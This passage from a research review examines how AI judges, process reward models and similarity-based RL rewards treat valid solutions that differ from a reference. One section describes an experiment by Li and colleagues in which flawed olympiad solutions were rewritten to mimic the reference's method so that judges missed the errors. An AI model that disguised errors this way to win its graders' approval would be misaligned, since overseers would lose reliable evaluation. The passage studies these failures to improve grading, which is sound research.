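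Extended reasoning made judges follow the reference more closely here too. With random replacements on the science questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49 points of accuracy without extended reasoning and 14 with it. So extended reasoning does not necessarily make a judge more independent of its reference, though the evidence comes from only a few models.

### A false reference and a different method

These experiments show that judges can defer to the reference, but they don't measure the penalty for a valid alternative. A false reference contradicts a correct answer, so a judge that trusts the reference has to reject the answer. A valid alternative doesn't contradict a correct reference. If the reference multiplies 10 by 9 and halves the result, a solution that adds the numbers from 9 down to 1 also gets 45, which gives the judge a reason to accept the unfamiliar method. The judge would penalize that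 solution only if it treated the reference's method as required.

The penalty for using a different method on short numerical questions is therefore probably much smaller than 29% to 60%. It is harder to predict for proofs and unfinished solutions because they have no final number to compare.

The physics figures are a better guide to the harm from mistakes in answer keys. If 5% of a benchmark's references had such errors, correct answers would lose roughly another 1% to 3% of their marks on average.

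### Flawed solutions that imitate the reference

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define "solution fixation" as a judge's tendency to fixate on the reference and penalize valid solutions that differ from it, but their mathematics experiment does not test this tendency.

The experiment started with flawed olympiad solutions in which the position of the error was known. DeepSeek-R1 extracted the theorems, techniques and type of proof from the official solution, and was instructed to rewrite the flawed solution to use them while keeping every error in its original step. The attack succeeded if a judge located the error before the rewrite but missed it afterwards. This happened in 47% of cases for the judge QwQ-32B and 36% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 11% and 8% for solutions that had not been attacked.

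All the rewritten solutions were invalid, so these rates measure false positives, not how judges treat valid alternatives. They suggest that an error is harder to find in a solution that uses the reference's method. ProofBench's graders made similar mistakes with proofs that imitated the marking scheme.

The rewriting may also have hidden some errors. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked judges to score 1,056 pairs of responses to a range of tasks and checked whether the better response in each pair scored higher. A model then reworded the worse response to resemble the reference, and the judges scored the pairs again.

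| Judge | Original pairs, no reference | Original pairs, with reference | Reworded pairs, no reference | Reworded pairs, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1% | 69.8% | 60.9% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 70.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6% | 72.6% | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| o4-mini | 73.6% | 76.3% | 64.9% | 63.9% |

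Rewording lowered the judges' accuracy by 6 to 11 points even when they could not see the reference, possibly because it made the worse responses read better. With the reference, accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points, so the reference accounts for about 3 to 6 points of the drop. A similar control for the mathematics attack would be to rewrite the same flawed solutions using a valid method that is not in the reference.

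The table also shows that every judge was more accurate on the original pairs with a reference, by 0.6 to 4.7 points, even though a language model, not experts, wrote the references. Li and colleagues cite *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier example of using reference answers to make judges more reliable. Together with the physics results, this is good evidence that removing the reference would make most judges worse overall. A developer who removed it to protect unusual solutions would have to accept more wrong solutions.

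### Correct answers missing from the reference list

Short factual answers allow a more direct test, because a list of accepted answers can be accurate but omit other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found 26 answers that were labeled incorrect based on a dataset's references but that human annotators judged factually correct. AI judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges that also saw facts retrieved for the question gave them average scores of 0.65 to 0.78.

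The researchers picked the 26 because a reference had already failed on them, so they don't measure how common the problem is. In a broader sample of 624 answers, a judge that used only the references wrongly rejected 66 correct answers and wrongly accepted 5 incorrect ones. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the references were incomplete.

Feng and colleagues used these findings to design a grader called FactForm. It accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer also contains an important factual error. If there is no match, it checks the answer against a short note compiled from Wikipedia. The search for this note uses only the question, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot influence the results. If the note doesn't settle whether the answer is correct, the judge uses its own knowledge and can give partial credit.

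On new questions, correct answers lost an average of 8.2% of their credit under FactForm, compared with 19.8% under a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts from the references alone. But FactForm also gave incorrect answers more credit, an average of 7.3% compared with 2.7%.

Correct answers missing from the reference can also change which method looks best. Feng and colleagues compared methods of estimating how likely a model's answer is to be correct, scoring each by the squared gap between its estimate and the verdict. Suppose one method is 100% confident in a correct answer and another is 72% confident. Their squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so the first scores better. If the answer is marked incorrect because the reference omits it, the errors become 1.00 and 0.52, and the second scores better. In a pilot with 141 answers, the methods that looked best under exact matching did worse than the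 model's own stated confidence when people judged the answers. In a repeat with new questions, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

An easy way to find gaps in a list of accepted answers is to look for answers marked wrong that many models share. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found several missing synonyms this way. Its judges were instructed to reject any synonym not on the list, so these would otherwise have counted as errors.

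### Credit for other conclusions in German law

In law, two sound opinions on the same case can reach opposite conclusions. An AI judge that grades against a single reference solution therefore needs a rule for answers that disagree with it, and two benchmarks for German law use different rules.

*BenGER* (2026) instructs its judge to use the model solution as the reference but to give comparable points to defensible alternatives that fit the facts and have a sound justification. Up to 20 of the 100 points depend on the result, and a different result can earn all 20 if the reasoning behind it is correct.

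Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, similarly say that departures from the model solutions to their 81 public law cases should earn credit only if they are legally sound. The prompt they gave their three AI judges is stricter. An answer gets full marks only if it covers every aspect of the reference in similar detail and reaches the same outcome. They also told the judges to disregard anything absent from the reference unless they are certain that it is correct and relevant.

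If the model solution finds that a city unlawfully banned a demonstration, and a student argues convincingly that the ban was lawful, the student could get full marks under *BenGER*'s rule but not under the wording of the *GPBAM* prompt. Under that wording, a judge who is unsure about an unfamiliar argument must also ignore it, whereas StepSTEM's judge gives credit when in doubt.

Nobody knows how many points answers lose under the stricter rule, because *GPBAM* has no human grades. Zubaer and colleagues did check that the model solutions score 100 and that solutions to the wrong case score 0. It would be useful to add an opinion by a second expert who reaches a different but defensible conclusion. Several people would need to grade it, since human marks for law exams vary widely. In a 2024 analysis by Hufeld, cited by Zubaer and colleagues, the harshest and most generous marks for the same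 answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

### Swapping two correct references

Measuring the penalty for an unfamiliar method requires changing only the reference. An experiment could adapt the four combinations that Lee and colleagues used, replacing the true and false answers with two correct methods, A and B. Each method needs a valid solution and a reference, written by different people so that the solutions don't share the references' wording. The same judge then scores each solution against each reference.

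Imaginary scores out of 7 might look like this:

| | Reference uses method A | Reference uses method B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution uses method A | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Solution uses method B | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Write s(A, B) for the score of the method A solution with the method B reference. Then

penalty = [s(A, A) − s(A, B) + s(B, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

The average gain from matching the reference is (6.8 − 6.0 + 6.4 − 5.6) / 2 = 0.8 points. An experiment with only the method A reference would show a gap of 1.2 points between the solutions. But 0.4 of those points don't come from the match, because the judge scores the method A solution 0.4 points higher when averaged over both references. The formula removes that difference, along with any effect of one reference raising the scores of both solutions.

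The test would be more useful if it also scored both solutions without a reference, which would show whether an unfamiliar reference lowers a solution's score or a familiar one raises it. Adding flawed versions of both solutions would show whether a matching reference helps the judge find errors or, as Li and colleagues' attack suggests, helps hide them. The test should also include unfinished solutions, since the judge can't confirm them by checking the final answer. The instructions must stay the same in every case, because stricter wording alone lowered scores in ProofBench.

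Yang and colleagues have already sorted solutions to competition problems by strategy, so researchers would mainly need to select pairs and have experts confirm that each solution is valid. The experiment could be small because each solution serves as its own control. If the penalty varied between problems with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 problems would give an estimate of the average penalty to within about 0.3 points.

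## Process reward models and the correct steps they mark wrong

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution using only the problem and the steps so far, so it cannot mark a step down for differing from a worked solution. It can still favor some routes over others, because it learns what a correct step looks like from labeled examples. A common, inexpensive way to label a step is to check whether a language model can get from it to the right answer. A correct step may fail this check because the model can't work out the next step.

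For a problem P and solution steps s₁ to s_T, the score for step t is a number between 0 and 1:

r_t = R(P, s₁, ..., s_t)

Training adjusts R to reduce the loss

−[y_t × ln(r_t) + (1 − y_t) × ln(1 − r_t)]

where the label y_t is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. If a correct step has the label 0 by mistake, a score of 0.9 costs 2.30 and a score of 0.1 costs only 0.11, so training pushes the score down. Developers often score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores or taking the lowest one. Either way, one low score can sink a correct solution.

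### Labels from people

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset of step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected from people following detailed instructions. Lightman and colleagues also showed that training a PRM requires finding only the first wrong step in a solution, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) notes. Their PRM outperformed reward models trained with outcome supervision, which did much to interest other developers in the method.

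People can label an unfamiliar step correct if they can follow it. The neutral label, for valid but unhelpful steps, is a bigger risk to valid alternatives, because a roundabout solution will contain more such steps. Those steps lose credit if the developer doesn't count neutral as correct.

### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many developers use a sampling model instead, a language model that tries to finish the solution from each step. Math-Shepherd, a widely used dataset, popularized this method. A program gives the sampling model the problem and the first t steps, has it continue to a final answer, and repeats this N times. It then compares the final answers with the reference answer. If k of the N continuations are right, the program can give step t either of two labels:

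- a soft label of k / N
- a hard label of 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight continuations per step and dropped every step after the first one labeled 0.

Suppose a solver begins a geometry problem by drawing an extra circle. The circle leads to a short proof, but the sampling model rarely knows how to use it and reaches the right answer from there only 10% of the time. All eight continuations then fail with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the program labels a correct step wrong. The risk depends heavily on how often the sampling model succeeds:

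| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 2% | 85% |

Soft labels also penalize the circle step. Its label averages 0.10, while a familiar step from which the model succeeds half the time averages 0.50, although both steps are correct.

The risk also adds up over a solution. If the success rate rises from 10% to 20% to 50% as the solver gets closer to the answer, the chance that the program marks at least one of the three correct steps wrong is 53%. A mistake on the first step also removes the other two correct steps from the training data.

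Sampling 29 continuations instead of eight reduces the chance of mislabeling the circle to below 5%. But it takes more than three times as much computation and makes the opposite error more common. If a solver makes an arithmetic slip and the sampling model corrects it in 10% of continuations, the slip has a 57% chance of being labeled correct with eight continuations and a 95% chance with 29. The method doesn't distinguish a good idea that the model struggles to use from a mistake that it sometimes repairs.

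OmegaPRM, another labeling method, tests fewer steps by using binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. In a solution with 16 steps, it can test step 8 first and then search only the earlier or the later half. If step 8 passes, OmegaPRM never tests the first seven steps, which protects an unfamiliar opening from a false negative. If step 8 is correct but fails, the search moves to the earlier steps and may mark one of them as the first error instead.

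### How often sampled labels are wrong

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven sampling models with the human labels for part of PRM800K. The models' labels matched the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, against the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Stronger sampling models did not solve the problem. In one family of general-purpose models, agreement was 61.0% at 7 billion parameters, 61.0% at 14 billion and 63.1% at 32 billion. One likely reason is that a stronger model can reach the right answer from more of the correct steps but can also recover from more of the wrong ones.

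These percentages combine false negatives and false positives, so they don't show how many correct steps the programs labeled wrong. Two examples that Xie and colleagues selected show both errors in the scores of a PRM trained on sampled labels. In one, a solver subtracts two base-3 numbers by converting them to base 10, and the PRM scored the correct conversion of the second number 0.403. In the other, a solver claims that 481 is prime, although it equals 13 × 37, and the PRM scored that step 0.889. Multiplying each solution's step scores gives 0.15 for the correct solution and 0.22 for the wrong one.

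Converting to decimals is a standard approach, so the low score for the conversion cannot be a penalty for an unfamiliar method. Sampled labels produce errors on routine steps too, so showing bias against valid alternatives would require finding more errors on unfamiliar steps than on routine ones.

### Correct solutions to hard problems

To isolate the effect of the labels, Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from continuations and the other with labels from an AI judge that assessed each step. They trained a third PRM on PRM800K and a fourth on the Math-Shepherd data. They tested all four on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error, if any. A PRM accepts a correct solution only if it flags none of the steps.

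| Source of the labels | Correct grade-school solutions accepted | Correct olympiad solutions accepted | First errors found in wrong olympiad solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 91.2% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| AI judge, same solutions | 99.0% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| People (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 95.9% | 93.8% | 7.4% |

The PRM rejected 58.7% of the correct olympiad solutions when trained on labels from sampled continuations, but only 2.9% with an AI judge's labels for the same training solutions. This is strong evidence that sampled labels can cause many false negatives.

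The figures are for whole solutions, so the error rate per step is much lower. If the olympiad solutions had seven steps each and the errors were independent, a PRM that accepted 88% of correct steps would accept 41% of correct solutions.

The Math-Shepherd data also has labels from continuations, but the PRM trained on it rejected only 6.2% of the correct olympiad solutions because it accepted almost everything, including most of the wrong solutions. The labeling method therefore does not determine whether a PRM will be too strict or too lenient.

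Zhang and colleagues explain the poor results by distinguishing a PRM from a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. Continuations measure that chance, so a PRM trained on them comes to act partly as a value model. On an olympiad problem, the chance may be low even after a flawless step. The PRM then gives the step a low score because the problem is hard, regardless of the solver's method.

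This explanation fits the sharp fall in acceptance from grade-school to olympiad problems. It also means that the 58.7% does not measure the penalty for valid alternatives. An unfamiliar method would receive an additional penalty only if the sampling model was less likely to finish it successfully than the usual method for the same problem. That is plausible, since common methods should appear more often in the model's training data, but an unusual idea can also make a problem easier.

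If the additional penalty exists, it should be smaller for solvers that reason like the sampling model. The sampling model can readily finish their solutions, so their correct steps will usually be labeled correct.

### Filtering and relabeling

The simplest precaution is to accept a step if any continuation succeeds. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring a larger share of successes, and the PRM got steadily worse as that share rose. If two of the eight continuations had to succeed, the program would mark the circle in the geometry example as wrong 81% of the time instead of 43%.

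They also filtered the data, keeping a solution only if the continuations and an AI judge agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. Training on these worked clearly better than training on all the sampled labels, and about as well as training on the judge's labels for the full set. A PRM they trained on a larger filtered dataset accepted 85.5% of correct olympiad solutions and found the first error in 55.7% of incorrect ones.

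But the filter discards disputed solutions instead of correcting their labels, which could make unfamiliar methods rarer in training. Suppose 10% of the valid solutions use an unfamiliar method with the three success rates above, the judge is always right, and the sampling model succeeds reliably on the other 90%. The filter would keep 47% of the unfamiliar solutions and nearly all the familiar ones, so the unfamiliar share would fall from 10% to about 5%. The labels would all be correct, but the PRM would train on fewer examples of unfamiliar methods, and trained scorers can be less reliable on material unlike their training data, as has happened with translation metrics.

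Xie and colleagues tried to correct the labels instead. First, an AI judge read the successful continuations and discounted any that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step being labeled. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%. Because this method can only change a label from correct to wrong, it removes false positives but not false negatives.

They then trained a PRM on the corrected labels, compared its scores with the labels, and replaced any label that differed from the score by more than a set amount, such as 0.3. A correct step labeled 0 would get a new label of 0.9 if the PRM scored it at 0.9. They repeated the process with smaller thresholds. The results on olympiad problems were:

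| Training labels | Correct solutions accepted | First errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 60.1% | 12.6% |
| After the judge's corrections | 61.2% | 22.5% |
| After relabeling as well | 60.5% | 35.8% |

The two corrections nearly tripled the share of errors found, but the PRM still rejected about 40% of correct solutions. On easier competition problems, the share of correct solutions it accepted rose only from 77.8% to 79.8%.

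Relabeling seems especially unlikely to fix wrong labels on unfamiliar steps. It works when a PRM has been trained on enough similar steps with the right label to detect a wrong one. If the sampling model fails on most steps of a certain kind, the PRM will learn to score them low, and its scores will agree with the wrong labels.

### Too strict or too lenient

Two benchmarks from 2025 report accuracy separately for correct and wrong steps. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *Socratic-PRMBench* with the same technique, using solutions whose steps they had sorted into six types, such as breaking a problem into parts or drawing a conclusion.

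| Model | PRMBench, correct steps | PRMBench, wrong steps | Socratic-PRMBench, correct steps | Socratic-PRMBench, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.6% | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 51.5% | 61.1% | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 88.5% | 42.7% | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o, as an AI judge | 82.9% | 58.2% | 83.0% | 57.5% |

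Most PRMs are too lenient. The 14 open PRMs on PRMBench were right about 82.4% of correct steps but only 35.5% of wrong ones.

The most extreme exception, Skywork-PRM-7B's result on Socratic-PRMBench, is doubtful. The model recognized only 22.7% of correct steps there, but Song and colleagues report two very different results for it. Their full results show 88.5% accuracy on correct steps and 42.7% on wrong ones, while a shorter comparison shows 30.1% and 79.7%. Li and colleagues ran their tests with software from PRMBench, which converts scores into verdicts using a threshold for each model. A threshold set too high would produce this pattern of rejecting nearly every step, so the 22.7% may reflect a setting rather than the model.

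The evidence against Math-Shepherd-7B is more consistent. It rejected 48.5% of correct steps on PRMBench and 26.7% on Socratic-PRMBench. Li and colleagues found that it tended to flag correct steps near the start of a solution. Its training labels may be the reason, because the sampling model has the most steps left to complete there and so is most likely to fail. But RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, another PRM trained by Math-Shepherd's method, accepted 95.0% of correct steps on PRMBench and rejected only 13.0% of wrong ones.

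In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trace the leniency partly to an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. A PRM will therefore do better in training if it marks steps it cannot classify as correct.

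A PRM will tend to accept an unfamiliar step that is hard to judge, which may protect valid alternatives but also protects mistakes. Not all PRMs have this tendency. GenPRM-7B, which Agrawal and colleagues also list, was right about 52.25% of correct steps and 73.92% of wrong ones.

PRMBench makes PRMs look slightly more lenient than they are because it counts redundant steps as wrong. In 758 of its 6,216 problems, the inserted flaw is an unnecessary step, such as a repeated calculation. The open PRMs flagged only 17.9% of these steps on average. Accepting them is a mistake if the score should measure efficiency, but not if it should measure validity. Song and colleagues suggest training PRMs on fewer neutral steps to make them stricter about redundancy. This might also make them stricter about longer valid solutions.

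### Several correct solutions to one problem

PRMBench includes a small test that comes closer to measuring how PRMs treat valid alternative solutions. Song and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ, write several solutions to the same problems and kept 165 that were correct. The open PRMs averaged 95.3 out of 100 on these, close to the human score of 96.2. Math-Shepherd-7B scored lowest, at 86.1.

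This is good evidence that most PRMs do not reject a solution merely because another correct one exists. It is weaker evidence about unusual methods, because one model wrote all the solutions and may have used the same few methods in different words. The test, on which RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scored 99.8, also contains no wrong steps, so a PRM can do well by accepting every step.

On Socratic-PRMBench, PRMs did worse with some types of reasoning than others. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored almost 80 on errors in steps that combined earlier conclusions, but less than 60 on errors in steps that divided the problem into parts. Li and colleagues suggest that the types PRMs did worse with are rarer in training data.

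The position of the first error could also explain this result. In the three types of reasoning where models did worst, the first error came at step 1.5, 3.0 or 3.1 on average, compared with 5.4 to 7.2 in the other three. Song and colleagues had already found that PRMs are better at catching errors that come later. General-purpose language models, which are not trained on PRM data, were also weaker on those three types. So it is unclear how much of the difference comes from rarity.

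*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, appears to offer more direct evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that PRMs prefer responses with similar underlying patterns. They had a model answer mathematics and programming questions and let PRMs select among the answers. They compared answers by measuring how strongly each one engaged the different weights of a reference model. The similarity between mathematics and programming answers was 26.75 without selection and 30.95 when PRMs had selected both sets.

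The comparison does not show that PRMs penalize unusual solutions. It measures whether a mathematics answer resembles a programming answer, not whether two solutions to one problem use the same method. The selected answers were also more often correct. On one programming test, selecting answers with a PRM trained on code raised accuracy from 82.9% to 89.0%. If correct answers resemble one another more than wrong ones do, choosing correct answers would raise the similarity even if the PRM had no preference for familiar patterns. Chen and colleagues could separate the two effects by comparing the selected answers with randomly chosen correct answers. Their example of a favored pattern, the model reconsidering its own work, is also closer to a writing habit than to a mathematical method.

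ProcessBench, PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench do not group correct solutions by how unusual their method is. Researchers could do so with the competition problems that Yang and colleagues sorted by strategy. For each correct solution, they would record how common its strategy is, how often a sampling model can finish it from each step, and its score from each of two PRMs. One PRM would be trained on labels from continuations, and the other on an AI judge's labels for the same solutions. If only the first PRM gave lower scores to unusual strategies, the continuation-based labels would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause would more likely be a shortage of such strategies in the training solutions, or an AI judge that shares the bias.

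### When rejecting correct solutions matters

Developers often use a PRM to pick the best of several solutions, which hides many false negatives because the PRM only has to rank one correct solution first. When Zhang and colleagues had their PRMs choose among eight solutions, the one that had rejected most of the correct olympiad solutions did best. It picked a solution with the right answer 65.9% of the time across seven tests, versus 64.9% for the PRM trained on human labels. Taking the most common answer did better than either, at 66.2%.

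A PRM that marks down every solution to a hard problem equally will still rank them in the right order. But a penalty for an unusual method can change the ranking, because it lowers one solution's score relative to others for the same problem.

An unusual step may barely affect some PRMs' scores. Four of the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so their scores often reflected the outcome more than the reasoning.

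Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Suppose a share p of solutions is correct, and a reward model accepts or rejects each one with a false positive rate of ρ⁺ and no false negatives. With enough solutions to choose from, the chance of selecting a correct one approaches

p / [p + (1 − p) × ρ⁺]

If half the solutions are correct and the false positive rate ρ⁺ is 20%, the limit is 83%, however many solutions the model writes. With false negatives but no false positives, the limit is 100%, and the model can approach it by writing more solutions.

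But real PRMs make both kinds of error, and false negatives then lower the limit too. With a false negative rate of ρ⁻, it becomes

p × (1 − ρ⁻) / [p × (1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p) × ρ⁺]

In the same example, a ρ⁻ of 50% lowers the limit from 83% to 71%, because the PRM accepts fewer correct solutions but just as many wrong ones. The rates may also differ between problems. If the only correct solutions a model can find for a problem use a method the PRM always rejects, generating more of them will not help. Even if accuracy does not suffer, the selected solutions will contain fewer unusual methods, and this loss can't be detected by counting right answers.

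To reduce false positives, Agrawal and colleagues train a PRM on pairs of steps, one of which should score higher than the other. The human labels in PRM800K gave them about 26,000 pairs. They expanded these to about 220,000 by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong if they came too early. In solving a quadratic equation, for example, writing the root before the intermediate simplifications would count as wrong, even though the root is correct.

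On PRMBench, the method reduced the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. But it judges the next step by the order and level of detail of one solution. In the handshake problem, a solution that goes straight from "each of 10 people has 9 partners" to "10 × 9 / 2 = 45" could get a low score because the training example multiplied first and halved in a later step.

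## Training a model to resemble a reference solution

When reinforcement learning uses a score as a reward, training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of solutions that scored highly. A penalty for valid alternatives therefore affects which methods the model later uses, whereas using the score only to choose among finished solutions leaves the model unchanged. Some developers still reward models for resembling a worked solution, mainly because this lets a model learn from problems it cannot yet solve.

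### Attempts that compete with one another

Many of these developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each attempt gets a reward r, and a program converts the rewards into advantages:

A = (r − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Papineni and colleagues expected BLEU's penalty for unusual phrasing to cancel out between systems if the metric treated them alike. A similar penalty cannot cancel out in training, because training compares one model's attempts with each other and the penalty applies only to those that depart from the reference.

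### A reward for each step

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split each worked solution into steps. For each step except the last, they gave the model the problem and the reference's earlier steps and asked for the next one. The model could first reason privately for as long as it liked, and only the step itself earned a reward:

R = 2M / T

T is the number of elements in the model's step and the reference step combined, and M is the number that match. A program finds the longest unbroken run of elements that the two steps share, then looks for more matches on either side. Identical steps score 1, steps with nothing in common score 0, and output in the wrong format scores −1.

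Suppose the reference for the handshake problem has established that each of 10 people has 9 partners, and its next step is 10 × 9 = 90. A solver could instead halve first, writing 10 / 2 = 5 and then 5 × 9 = 45. If each number or sign counts as one element, this step shares "10" and "=" with the reference, so its reward is 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4. The faulty step 10 × 10 = 100 also shares the multiplication sign and gets 0.6. For a group of four attempts, the rewards and advantages would be:

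| Attempt | Similarity reward | Advantage | Right-answer reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 9 = 90 | 1.0 | +0.96 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 10 × 9 = 90 | 1.0 | +0.96 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 10 / 2 = 5 | 0.4 | −1.35 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 10 × 10 = 100 | 0.6 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

The last two columns are for the case where each solver finishes the problem without further mistakes and gets a reward of 1 for the right answer. The similarity reward discourages the valid alternative more than twice as strongly as the error, while the right-answer reward encourages all three valid attempts equally.

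Training also never tests whether halving first would have worked, because the next training example starts from the reference's steps again. Deng and colleagues got better results when they also gave the model the title of the next step. If that title is something like "Multiply people by partners", a solver that halves first is ignoring an instruction. Scale AI similarly repaired some SWE-Bench Pro tasks by adding the reference's requirements to the instructions.

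The researchers trained coding agents with the same reward, comparing commands instead of mathematical steps. In one of their examples, the reference agent starts looking for a piece of code called `OriginValidator` by listing every Python file:

`find /testbed -type f -name "*.py" | grep -v "__pycache__" | sort`

Another agent could search for the name directly:

`grep -rn "class OriginValidator" /testbed`

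Comparing the two commands character by character gives the more direct search a reward of only about 0.23.

### Results against imitation and right-answer rewards

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They compared their method with imitation, which trains the model to reproduce the reference word for word, and with training that rewards right answers. The table gives their reported average over seven scores, and the average of the three scores that came from 32 attempts at each problem.

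| Training | Reported average | Average over 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Imitation of R1's full reasoning | 16.6% | 12.0% |
| Imitation of R1's final solutions | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Right-answer reward | 24.5% | 23.5% |
| Right-answer reward, starting partway through the reference | 26.6% | 23.3% |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9% | 23.5% |
| Similarity of each step | 27.6% | 23.9% |
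| Similarity of each step, then right-answer reward | 28.3% | 24.7% |

Rewarding step-by-step similarity worked clearly better than training by imitation, which made the model worse than it had been before training. Deng and colleagues blame the rigidity of imitation, which trains the model to copy every word of a long demonstration, whereas their reward gives partial credit and does not constrain the model's private reasoning.

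The lead over the right-answer reward is less certain. The seven scores listed for step-by-step similarity average 26.9%, not the reported 27.6%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Four of the seven also come from a single attempt at each problem, and in two of those tests one problem is worth 3.3 points. In the three competitions scored over 32 attempts, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points, and the right-answer reward is slightly ahead in two of them.

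In coding, the agent trained on similarity fixed 14.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it was told which files to edit, compared with 8.4% for an agent trained by imitation and 5.8% for the original model. The imitation agent was trained on different data, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison did not include an agent trained on right answers.

### Learning from failed attempts

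A model can't learn from a right-answer reward when every attempt fails. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts in a group will fail. They then get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change. Similarity rewards differ even among failed attempts, so the model can still learn which ones came closer to the reference.

Penalizing valid alternatives also does the least damage on these problems, because a model that almost never succeeds produces few of them. As the model improves, more of the unfamiliar steps that the reward discourages will be correct. This is a good reason to reward similarity first and switch to rewarding correct answers later, as Deng and colleagues did in their most successful training.

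Switching to a right-answer reward may not bring back a lost method, however, because that reward can only reinforce methods the model still tries. If similarity training cuts the share of attempts that use a method from 10% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one attempt in a group of eight uses it falls from 57% to 0.8%.

### Matching key steps

StepGRPO, the training method that Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *R1-VL*, gives resemblance much less weight. It trains models to reason about images. For each question, GPT-4 extracts a few key steps from one worked solution, and the researchers add equivalent wordings, so that "6 divided by 3 equals 2" also matches 6/3 = 2. If k is the share of key steps that a solution contains, its reward for accuracy is:

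- 1 + 0.1k for a right answer
- 0.1k for a wrong answer
- 0 for no answer

The researchers describe key steps as necessary for reaching the solution, but a step taken from one solution may be unnecessary in another. The handshake sum contains neither 10 × 9 = 90 nor 90 / 2 = 45, so it would get 1.0 instead of 1.1.

StepGRPO adds another point for layout if a solution describes the image and explains the approach, then works through the steps, and then gives the answer. The researchers call this a reward for validity, but it checks that the parts are present and in order, not that the steps follow from one another. A right answer can therefore lose ten times as much for an unusual layout as for an unusual method. A right answer with an unusual layout and no key steps gets 1.0 in total, less than the 1.1 given to a wrong answer with the required layout and all the key steps.

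The small weight on key steps protects valid alternatives only while some attempts fail. Consider two groups of four attempts, all in the required layout:

| Attempt | Reward in a mixed group | Advantage | Reward when all are right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all key steps | 2.10 | +0.65 | 2.10 | +0.58 |
| Right, all key steps | 2.10 | +0.65 | 2.10 | +0.58 |
| Right, no key steps | 2.00 | +0.42 | 2.00 | −1.73 |
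| Wrong with half the key steps, or right with all | 1.05 | −1.72 | 2.10 | +0.58 |

In the mixed group, training still encourages the valid alternative. When all four answers are right, their rewards differ only because some resemble the reference solution more than others, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. The alternative then gets about the same negative advantage as the wrong answer in the mixed group.

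Developers could avoid this by giving credit for key steps only when the final answer is wrong. All four correct attempts would then earn the same reward, so training would discourage none of them. But a lucky guess would earn as much as a sound derivation.

This change might barely reduce accuracy. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the model scored 62.3% after training on right answers alone and 62.4% after training on key steps as well. Adding the layout reward raised this to 63.5%. The paper's two figures for the model before this training, 61.2% and 61.7%, differ by 0.5 points, so a difference of 0.1 points is no evidence that matching key steps helped.

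### BLEU as the whole reward

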